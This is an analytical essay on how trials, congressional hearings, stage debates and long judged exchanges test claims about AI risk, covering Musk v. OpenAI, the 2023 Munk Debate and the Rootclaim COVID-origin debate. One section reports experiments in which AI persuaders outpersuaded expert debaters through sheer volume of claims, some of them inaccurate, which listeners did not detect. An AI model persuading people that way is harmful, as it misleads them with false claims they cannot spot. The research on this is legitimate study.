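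A lawyer could ask Musk about a desert festival, but an expert could not tell the jury that AI might cause a catastrophe. This makes sense in a dispute about what the founders agreed to in 2017, though it looks absurd to anyone who came to learn about AI risk.

The expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Gonzalez Rogers found him qualified to discuss AI's risks but objected to his fourth opinion because of the probabilities of human extinction cited in his report. OpenAI's lawyers said these figures were unsourced and that Russell had not analyzed them himself. At a pretrial conference, Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. The judge ruled that an expert can't just repeat what others have said, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed whatever the jury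 could learn from unsupported numbers.

That exchange was probably the closest the case came to testing the extinction claim, but the jury never heard it. It still produced a useful concession, because podcast guests often quote other researchers' odds of doom and listeners seldom learn whether the guest believes them.

The argument resumed on April 30, before the jury came in. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event and argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates. The judge replied that Russell could say nothing about catastrophe or extinction. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she said, "I believe that you believe that," and added that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology. She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial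 intelligence" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

### Stuart Russell's testimony

Russell testified on May 4 as Musk's only expert on the technology itself. He charged $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The fee explains little about his opinions, though jurors might reasonably discount a witness who charges that much. He had argued for tighter oversight of AI companies for years, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

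He told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had led to psychosis. He also described a winner-take-all race in which the first company to develop AGI would gain "a very big advantage". The court gave Molo's side thirty minutes to question him. According to TechYes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), which reproduces a live blog, opposing counsel objected that some of his answers were speculative. The judge also struck a remark about Mythos, an Anthropic model, as outside the permitted scope.

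On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers focused on how little Stuart Russell's evidence had to do with Musk's case. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that Russell was not there to assess the company's internal safety policies or examine its corporate documents in detail. He could describe the pressures on every AI company without showing that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

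This was good lawyering, but it did not do much to strengthen or weaken Russell's claims about AI. OpenAI had no strong motive to attack them, since Brockman had testified that the technology was "transformative" and the company's stated mission assumes that someone has to develop AGI carefully. The economic models of disclosure assume an opponent who gains by refuting the claim. OpenAI gained just as much by showing that Russell's claims didn't matter to the case, which was far easier.

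### Musk's cross-examination

Questioned by Molo in front of the jury, Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the control of anyone who hoped to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, did not dispute the danger but tried to show that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AGI as OpenAI did. He had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are all for-profit companies, and that xAI had not released its latest models for anyone to use and modify. He brought up a 2025 bid by Musk and other investors for OpenAI's assets, as well as the 2023 pause letter, which Musk had signed shortly before incorporating xAI. Asked why he hadn't disclosed his plans,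 Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

If a man says that profit-seeking companies will get everyone killed and then founds one, he may not fully believe it, or he may think that he alone can be trusted. Either possibility weakens his authority as a witness to the danger, but not the case that the danger is real.

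Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that Savitt repeatedly compared Musk's answers with what he had said under oath before the trial, including about what he had read in a 2018 term sheet, a document setting out a proposed deal. Savitt also compared them with the previous day's testimony, in which Musk had said OpenAI could take outside investment as long as it capped investors' profits. On Thursday, Musk said it depended on how high the cap was. Savitt suggested that Musk's answer the day before had been incomplete, and Musk replied that few answers would be complete "if you cut me off all the time".

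He had a point that the height of the cap matters, since a cap of a thousand times the original investment would hardly restrain anyone. A witness limited to short answers may have no chance to say so. Yet the qualification also happened to help his case, because he had not objected when OpenAI took capped investments in 2019 and 2021. Jurors needed his answers from both days to decide whether he was clarifying his position or changing it, and Savitt gave them both.

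Musk complained about the questioning throughout. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Atty Of Tricking Jury In Fiery Cross* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on Wednesday he accused Savitt of asking "false" questions meant to "trick" him and the jurors. When Musk asked whether he could answer without interruption, Savitt replied, "I don't know," according to Bloomberg Law's *Ringside at Musk's Combative Week in Court*.

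At least one of the questions was a doubtful test of what Musk knew. Savitt asked whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", and Musk asked why it would be a card. TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, counts this against him because his own company issues such documents. But Axios explains that "safety card" is an informal name for a system card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and that xAI calls its version a model card. Musk may have known about the document but not the nickname. His answer was more revealing when Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk said that the company couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, which is a reason to expect bad procedures but doesn't show that he knew what the procedures were.

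Pressing for a definite answer did produce an admission on a plain matter of fact. When asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok, Musk first called this a general practice among AI companies. When asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly."

Savitt did less well with open-ended questions. He asked why Musk had never started a nonprofit to pursue AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk said, and asked why he would create another one.

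Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, needed only to show that Musk had known the grounds for his complaint years before he sued. He first got Musk to acknowledge his earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant. Cohen then showed him a September 2020 post in which Musk had written, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk said he had meant it at the time but Altman had later reassured him. Cohen confirmed the date of the post and stopped.

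### The attack on Altman's credibility

Altman testified in the trial's third week. Musk's lawyers confronted him with testimony from three former OpenAI leaders: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; and Helen Toner, a board member. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and OpenAI reinstated him within days.

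According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, the lawyers also raised criticism from earlier in Altman's career and OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Both honest and dishonest executives would say this, so his answer isn't evidence either way.

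Testimony from Altman's former colleagues is better evidence, because they saw behavior that outsiders could not. But they had also fallen out with him or left, and several had taken part in the struggle over his dismissal. A jury can weigh that history when a witness has testified and lawyers for both sides have had a chance to question her. Gonzalez Rogers made a similar distinction before the trial. She excluded deposition answers that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal, because no witness had written it, but allowed questions to Toner about an article she had written.

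Altman's honesty matters to AI safety because the public depends on company leaders for much of what it knows about unreleased systems. If a leader misleads his own board, outsiders have reason to demand the underlying records. But testimony about Altman's candor could not establish whether OpenAI's models are safe, since an honest leader can still run a dangerous project.

### A verdict about dates

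On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk had three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

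The jurors answered only the questions about timing and didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also didn't rule on whether Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had improperly hired away its staff.

Both sides promptly claimed more than the jury had found. Savitt said that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal, called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The finding suggests that jurors doubted Musk's account of when he understood what was happening at OpenAI, but it gives a listener no reason to be more confident about whether OpenAI broke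 its promises.

### Legislative hearings

Members of a congressional committee don't have to show that a question bears on a legal claim, so they can ask about extinction directly. But they rarely have time to pursue the answer, because each member usually gets about five minutes and the next often changes the subject. Members may send written questions afterward, and the witness's staff and lawyers can spend weeks on the replies. These can include figures that nobody would remember on the spot, but no one can interrupt if a reply is evasive.

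Altman's first appearance before the Senate, in May 2023, shows how a direct question can fail. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement in which Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked about his biggest nightmare, and Altman responded by talking about jobs.

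Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside Altman, followed up by pointing out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that he had never said what it was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many different ways. Marcus, a knowledgeable critic, got a better answer than the senator had, just as Daniel Kokotajlo got a better answer from Arvind Narayanan by asking him for a number. A cross-examiner would have then asked Altman to describe one of those ways.

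Two months later, Russell testified to the same Senate subcommittee, where he could speak freely about losing control of AI. At the same hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. His forecast was easier to check than most because it gave a time frame. But the hearing process doesn't require the committee to recall witnesses and compare their forecasts with what happened.

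Questioners' aims also affect what witnesses have to defend. At the 2023 hearing, where several senators favored regulation, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. In May 2025, he told a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who wanted light regulation, that requiring government approval before companies could release AI systems would be "disastrous". Altman may have had good reasons for changing his emphasis. A lawyer in Savitt's position would have read the 2023 answer aloud and made him explain the change, but a chairman who likes the new answer has little incentive to press him on it.

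### What it would take to question the danger itself

Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in Oakland that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI has damaged humanity. The danger would have to be part of the legal claim in such a trial, as it would be if someone sued to stop a company from building a system because it was unsafe. Lawyers could then demand the company's test results and question the people who ran the tests.

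Company leaders' own warnings would be easier to use in such a case than the probabilities in Russell's report. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party's own statement generally isn't hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party. A lawyer could read an AI executive's warning to the jury and ask what it was based on. The executive would have to defend the estimate, disown it or admit that it was a guess, and the public would learn something from any of those answers. An outside expert would still have to give his own opinion and explain a reliable method for reaching it. A forecast of extinction might fail that test even if evidence about a specific system's behavior passed.

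Such a case could also end before anyone testified, if a judge found that the plaintiffs had no right to sue or that the law offered no remedy. Congress faces no such obstacle, and House rules have long allowed a committee to let selected members or staff question a witness for up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. In half an hour, one prepared questioner could take a witness through an old forecast, the evidence behind it and what would change the witness's mind. The House that convenes in January 2027 could do this with any AI executive it calls, if committee members were willing to give up some of their own time on camera.

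## Public debates and audience votes

Public confrontations over AI risk are usually Oxford-style debates, in which two teams argue over a set motion and the audience picks the winner. Most of these confrontations have no prepared questioner. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the format used by the American series Intelligence Squared, now called Open to Debate. Each speaker gives a seven-minute opening statement. The teams then spend about half an hour answering each other, the moderator and the audience, and each speaker finishes with a two-minute closing statement.

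In a before-and-after vote, audience members vote for, against or undecided at the start and end of the debate. The side that gains more percentage points wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of Intelligence Squared's results, gives an example in which support for a motion rises from 40% to 45% while opposition rises from 35% to 43%. The opponents win because they gained eight points and the supporters gained five, although the motion still has more supporters.

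### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The best-known stage debate about AI risk was held in Toronto on June 22, 2023, as part of the Munk Debates series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher, had helped lead the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the motion with Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute.

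The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023). Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. First, an AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours. Second, someone who wants to kill people might get hold of a very capable system. Third, companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything. LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem" and compared worrying about it now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said that if superhuman AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, people would not build it.

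On stage, Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far off but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He now thought it might take five to twenty years. Mitchell thought that it was too remote to take seriously and that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. At the end the split was 64% to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won. The organizer's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a swing of three points, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported four the following week. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded shares are three points apart. Three is the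 better figure to quote because it comes from the organizer and matches the published shares.

A third figure, 61% to 39%, appears at the end of the video. Karl von Wendt explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system apparently broke down in the hall, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organization knows how many people replied.

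### Where the two sides missed each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, listed five ways in which the speakers talked past each other. One was whether to count future safety work when assessing the danger. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while his opponents said people had to admit the risk for engineers to solve it. Byrnes said a city's statistics might show that fires rarely spread from block to block, but the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, should still take the possibility seriously. Bengio made a similar point on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions meant admitting "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

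The speakers also kept straying from the motion. They argued about how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether chatbots would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. They also argued about what governments should do, which is a separate question from whether the danger exists. Mitchell argued that the topic took attention away from misinformation and bias. Byrnes thought this argument assumed the motion was false instead of showing it. He also thought both teams mixed their arguments with appeals to mood and group loyalty.

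Byrnes was partisan, but *Munk debate on AI*, a 2025 post more sympathetic to LeCun, also criticizes the speakers for not really debating the motion. It quotes Tegmark saying that his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun calling the risk "negligible". A listener who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have agreed with Tegmark and been unsure whether to agree with LeCun. The motion set no probability or date, so people with the same estimate could vote on opposite sides.

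A vote against the motion was just as ambiguous. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and people would keep control of it, whereas Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable future. Strong evidence that superhuman AI was ten years away would defeat Mitchell's argument but not LeCun's. The final 36% against the motion combines people persuaded by either of them.

Even attentive viewers could misunderstand an important number. In his summary, von Wendt originally wrote that Bengio had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and came from a show of hands he had requested at a workshop of AI researchers, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

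LeCun revealed more about the *crux*, the question whose answer would change his mind, in his interview with Griffiths. He said that if scaling up current chatbots led to human-level AI, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't expect that to happen, and bet that more controllable systems would replace such chatbots within five years, by June 2028. He also had a design for safe AI, but nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". Moments later he said he had a solution and wasn't worried. A cross-examiner would have confronted him with both statements. Byrnes thought LeCun's design was probably the main reason they disagreed, because Byrnes expected it to produce AI that ignored human interests.

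### What a three-point swing can hide

Suppose 1,000 people vote in a debate that starts at 67% to 33%, and each team wins over 10% of the other's supporters.

| | For at the end | Against at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 670 for at the start | 603 | 67 |
| 330 against at the start | 33 | 297 |
| Total | 636 | 364 |

The result rounds to 64% to 36%, the same as in Toronto, although both teams were equally persuasive. The skeptics gain because they have twice as many opponents to convert. If a share *r* of each side switches, a majority of share *p* changes by

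−*r*(2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.67 and *r* = 0.1, that is a loss of 3.4 points. To avoid losing, Bengio and Tegmark had to persuade skeptics at twice the rate they lost supporters. If they had persuaded 13% of the skeptics and lost 11% of their own supporters, the result would still have rounded to 64%, and they would have lost the debate despite being more persuasive.

How many people a team can convert depends largely on how much support it has at the start. This weakens a possible defense of the rule, which is that the skeptics in the example did convert more people, 67 against 33. In an Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that a team with no supporters at the start can't lose.

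Real debates show the same pattern. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson looked at 27 debates from one series and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained a lot. He guessed that giving a view half the time in a prominent debate makes it seem closer to equally plausible. The economist Alex Tabarrok had argued in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009) that if audiences weigh arguments rationally and the teams are evenly matched on average, the majority should sometimes grow and sometimes shrink, with no overall trend. A majority that nearly always shrinks must do so for some reason other than the quality of the arguments. A three-point drop from 67% is therefore weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell argued better, and even weaker evidence that they were right.

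The totals also don't show how many people switched sides. A few days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds. In the example above, the swing is about the same, but 10% switched. If the same people voted both times, the published result is consistent with anywhere from 3% to 69% of them switching. Organizers could settle this by publishing a table like the one above. Intelligence Squared's data already include categories such as "For before and Against after", so its audiences can learn how many people each team converted.

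### Who votes, and how honestly

When the second vote comes by email, the result can change because one side replies at a higher rate. If 50% of the motion's supporters in Toronto and 57% of its opponents had replied, the split would have gone from 67–33 to 64–36 without anyone changing their mind. People who think their side has just won may be more likely to reply. The Soho Forum, a debate series in New York, avoids this problem by counting only people who vote both times.

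Its organizer, Gene Epstein, admits another weakness in his *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. People can game the system by voting against their real opinion at the start and for it at the end. He believes that the vast majority vote honestly, but a small minority could account for a three-point swing. If the Toronto audience had really been split 64–36 all along, one skeptic in twelve could have produced the entire swing by pretending to support the motion at first. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

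Some voters who say they are undecided may also already lean one way. In the first vote at one Intelligence Squared debate, 30% of the audience said they were undecided on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and Tabarrok doubted that so many could really have no view. If they did lean one way, the team on that side could gain their votes at the end and appear to have persuaded them.

The audience isn't a sample of the public, either. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superhuman AI. After a short talk, he took questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded (*Views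 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from around 50% to 70%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question, but that question didn't assume companies would be largely unimpeded.

People who already fear AI are more likely to attend an event about a book with that title, so the changes in opinion are more interesting than the starting estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers had the most to learn from Soares but were also the least able to notice what he left out, and the survey can't show which of these explains the difference. The audience also became more confident on average,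 but there is no way to know whether it became more accurate. Because there was no comparison group and no opposing speaker, the survey can't show how a debate would have changed the same people's views.

### What wins these debates

In the most detailed research on Intelligence Squared, Zhang and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015 to find out whether winners stick to their own message or respond to the other side.

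In the study, a team's talking points were the words it used much more than its opponents did in the opening speeches. In a debate on whether millennials stand a chance, one team's talking points included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's "economy" and "volunteer". When open discussion began, teams used their own talking points less and their opponents' more. Eventual winners cut back on their own slightly more than losers did, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

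The clearest difference was that winners took up more of the points their opponents first raised during the discussion (p < 0.01), usually to attack them. In a sample of 50 such points, readers found that the other side had challenged 26 and supported 7, while most of the rest were different ideas that happened to share a word. This fits the hope that audiences reward speakers who answer objections. Alvin Goldman thought such answers might help a novice choose between experts.

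Using these patterns, however, Zhang and colleagues could pick the winner only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counts of laughter and applause did almost as well, at 60%. Hanson's 27 debates also suggest that a before-and-after vote doesn't separate persuasion from the audience's prior leanings, although Zhang and colleagues chose the format because they thought it did. If teams that start out unpopular also spend more time attacking what their opponents say, their unpopularity could explain some of the apparent benefit of engaging.

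Open to Debate, which runs the series, says that its audiences change their minds "quite a bit" and that good arguments make a difference. Both claims may be true, but the research on winners measured whether speakers engaged with their opponents and did not check whether what they said was correct.

### Persuasion without a better case

Experiments with AI debaters help separate a speaker's skill from the merits of the position, because researchers can give different speakers the same position to defend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the persuaders held text conversations with members of the public about ten UK policy positions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to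 £1,000.

The debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Even after the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, it still moved agreement about four points more than they did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed.

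The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People also couldn't tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

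The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more optimistic. He argues that if facts are what persuade people, that is good news for human reasonableness, because what anyone can be persuaded of will depend on what a speaker can reasonably claim about reality. He has a point that the AI relied on information rather than a sinister trick. But his conclusion requires listeners to give less weight to false claims, and these listeners gave true and false claims about the same weight.

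No opponent was present in these conversations, so an audience watching a debate may be better protected, though perhaps not by much, because an opponent may not have time to answer every claim. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 100 written Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was already about two years old when the paper appeared, and it won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to move toward the side they thought had won.

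Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that writes speeches, cross-examinations and rebuttals and delivers them through an animated talking head in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. Expert debate coaches preferred its arguments and evidence to human-prepared ones. Organizations on either side of the AI argument could use such tools to coach their speakers, which would make a polished performance an even poorer sign of expertise.

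In the UK conversations, changing who argued for a position moved opinion by more points than the Munk debate in Toronto moved its audience. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since one measures strength of agreement and the other counts votes. Still, the Munk result might have been different with four other speakers, which is a reason for caution about reading it as a verdict on AI.

Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. A vote taken at the end of a debate may mostly record short-lived changes like these. The Munk Debates' published result includes no later poll, so it is unknown whether the three-point shift lasted.

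### Whether experts should debate at all

Conjecture, an AI safety company whose staff mostly expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has made a standing offer to debate AI risk in public. It argues that debates spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments, and that arguing in public forces people to be consistent over time or to adjust their beliefs when the evidence changes. It prefers live-streamed discussions and prioritizes opponents with more reach or prominence.

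One reader replied that this was "extremely not true" and that public debates "very rarely converge towards truth". The reader wrote that many things sound good in a debate but fail under careful analysis, and that the need to impress an audience works against honest inquiry.

The record of the Munk Debate supports the reader's view of the evening itself. The audience's overall opinion barely changed, the speakers kept straying from the motion, and the vote doesn't show whether anyone became better informed. Conjecture's point about consistency is stronger because it doesn't depend on the audience. A recorded debate leaves statements that critics can quote for years, such as Tegmark's "not zero percent". But interviews can produce such statements too, as LeCun's five-year bet did. Choosing opponents for the size of their following also helps publicity more than it helps test their claims.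 Exchanges that run for weeks or have appointed judges avoid some of these problems.

Hanson concluded from his 27 debates that a side that is already ahead has good reason to refuse to debate, at least if its refusal won't become public and count against it. By that reasoning, Bengio and Tegmark should have declined their debate, because their side was already ahead.

Experiments on settled science give another reason to refuse. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many members of an expert panel took each side of various questions. Some people also read comments from one expert on each side. These readers distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided, even though they had also seen the full count. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Researchers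 call this *false balance*. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that giving climate skeptics equal space in news articles made readers think scientists agreed less about climate change. Stating how strongly the evidence favored one side reduced the effect.

Refusing to take part in a debate can also do harm. In six experiments published in 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch presented people with a public discussion in which a speaker denied established science, for example by arguing against vaccination. A defender of the science corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's misleading techniques, did both, or didn't respond. The speaker did the most damage to people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated when nobody responded. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and doing both was no better than doing one. Rebuttals didn't backfire, even among groups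 likely to resist them. But they didn't undo all the damage, so Schmid and Betsch thought refusing to take part made sense if it would get the event cancelled.

Their results are compatible with Hanson's. The favored side may do better with no event than with a debate, but it does better with a debate than with an event where the other side speaks unopposed. AI researchers who turn down a debate seldom end up with no event, because the opponent can go on a podcast alone the following week.

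### Settled science and divided experts

Schmid and Betsch, like the researchers who ran the debate experiments, knew which speaker was wrong. Nobody knows that in a debate about extinction from AI, but the finding still implies that a side that stays away is likely to lose support, whether or not it is right. So an audience that hears only one side shouldn't treat the other's absence as an admission of weakness. The finding also applies directly to narrow factual errors within a debate. If a speaker makes a false statement about what an AI system did in a test and the opponent lets it pass, some listeners will probably believe it.

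The charge of false balance is harder to apply to debates about AI risk, because it depends on how expert opinion is distributed. The 2023 survey of AI researchers quoted by Kestin and Soares gives some idea of that distribution. The mean estimate of the risk was 16.2%, far above the 5% median, because a minority of the 1,321 respondents gave very high figures. Experts are therefore divided, as a debate with speakers on both sides suggests.

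But the Munk debate gave a misleading picture of how researchers are divided. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark took to be about one in a hundred million. Mitchell gave no number but considered the risk negligible. None of the three was near 5%. A viewer who assumed the debaters were representative of the field would have concluded that researchers either expect disaster or dismiss it, when the typical survey respondent considered it unlikely but far from negligible. Griffiths could have corrected that impression by reading out survey results before the first vote, much as Imundo and Rapp's statement corrected the news articles. The results would not have shown who was right, and Koehler's experiments suggest that hearing two vivid speakers would have weakened the effect of the numbers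 anyway.

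## Long exchanges between opponents

Speakers in the Munk Debate had a few minutes for each point and kept straying from the motion, and the audience voted without giving reasons. Other organizers have tried to do better by giving opponents hours or weeks, choosing judges whom both sides accept, and conducting some of the argument in writing.

### Fifteen hours on the origin of COVID-19

The most thorough attempt was a debate about the origin of COVID-19, not AI. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that calculates probabilities for disputed questions, and offers to bet $100,000 that its conclusions are right. One of them was that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet and argued that the virus had spread from animals sold at a market in the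 city.

Wilf and Miller advertised for judges and agreed on two, a biotech entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. They paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to weigh the evidence. Each began with 90-minute arguments from both sides, followed by three hours of questions from the judges and the opponent. Yuri Deigin, another biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. The judges then wrote separate decisions, and either could declare a draw.

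The extra time let the debaters pursue a factual claim through several replies. In a stage debate with two minutes per reply, the audience would probably have heard only the claim and a denial. Wilf said there had been 92 suspected cases before the first known one at the market, which would mean the virus was already spreading elsewhere. Miller answered that investigators from the World Health Organization had followed up these patients and found that none had COVID. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, the investigators had searched the records of 76,253 illnesses, found 92 that could have been COVID and rejected all of them on closer review. They traced 67 of the patients, whose blood tests were all negative, but warned that tests so long afterward couldn't rule out an earlier infection. Miller was right that nobody had confirmed the cases,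 though the evidence against them was a little weaker than he made it sound.

Both judges decided for Miller. One wrote 30,000 words explaining why and the other 10,000, so anyone who doubts the verdict can check their reasoning for mistakes, which is not possible with an audience vote.

Two matching verdicts are stronger evidence when the judges' errors are independent. Miller guessed beforehand that a smart, unbiased judge would side with him 80% of the time. If good judges are right that often, the odds that two agreeing judges are right are 16:1 when their errors are independent. The odds are only 4:1 when the judges always err together, for example because one debater had a bad night or both judges missed the same flaw. For two judges who watched the same 15 hours of argument, the odds are somewhere in between.

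People outside the debate also favored an animal origin. A team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put its probability at 75%, and scientists favored it in a survey of 168. The superforecasters had named the debate as one of ten especially interesting sources, so their estimate wasn't fully independent of it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raised his probability of an animal origin from about 50% to 90% after following the debate. Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its probability of a laboratory leak.

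### The complaint about extreme numbers

Wilf thought the judges had mishandled probabilities. Miller had argued that if the virus came from a laboratory, the first known case could have been anyone in Wuhan. About one resident in 10,000 sold goods at the market, so the chance that the first case would be a vendor there was 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that odds like these are seldom justified, because they ignore the chance that the argument itself is wrong. A DNA test may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching an innocent person at random, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that.

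The effect is large even if the argument is very probably sound. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that Miller's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, a leaked virus had a one-in-ten chance of surfacing at the market. The probability becomes

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, which makes the evidence eleven times weaker.

Wilf said he had already made this kind of allowance in his own numbers. The virus has an unusual feature, a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the human airways. Wilf could have put the chance that this site evolved naturally at 1 in a million, but he said 1 in 20. If a judge took both men's numbers at face value, and assumed that each piece of evidence was certain under the other theory, the two pieces together would favor Miller by 500:1. If Wilf had said 1 in a million, they would have favored him by 100:1. A judge who doesn't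 ask how each side arrived at its numbers will therefore reward the less cautious side.

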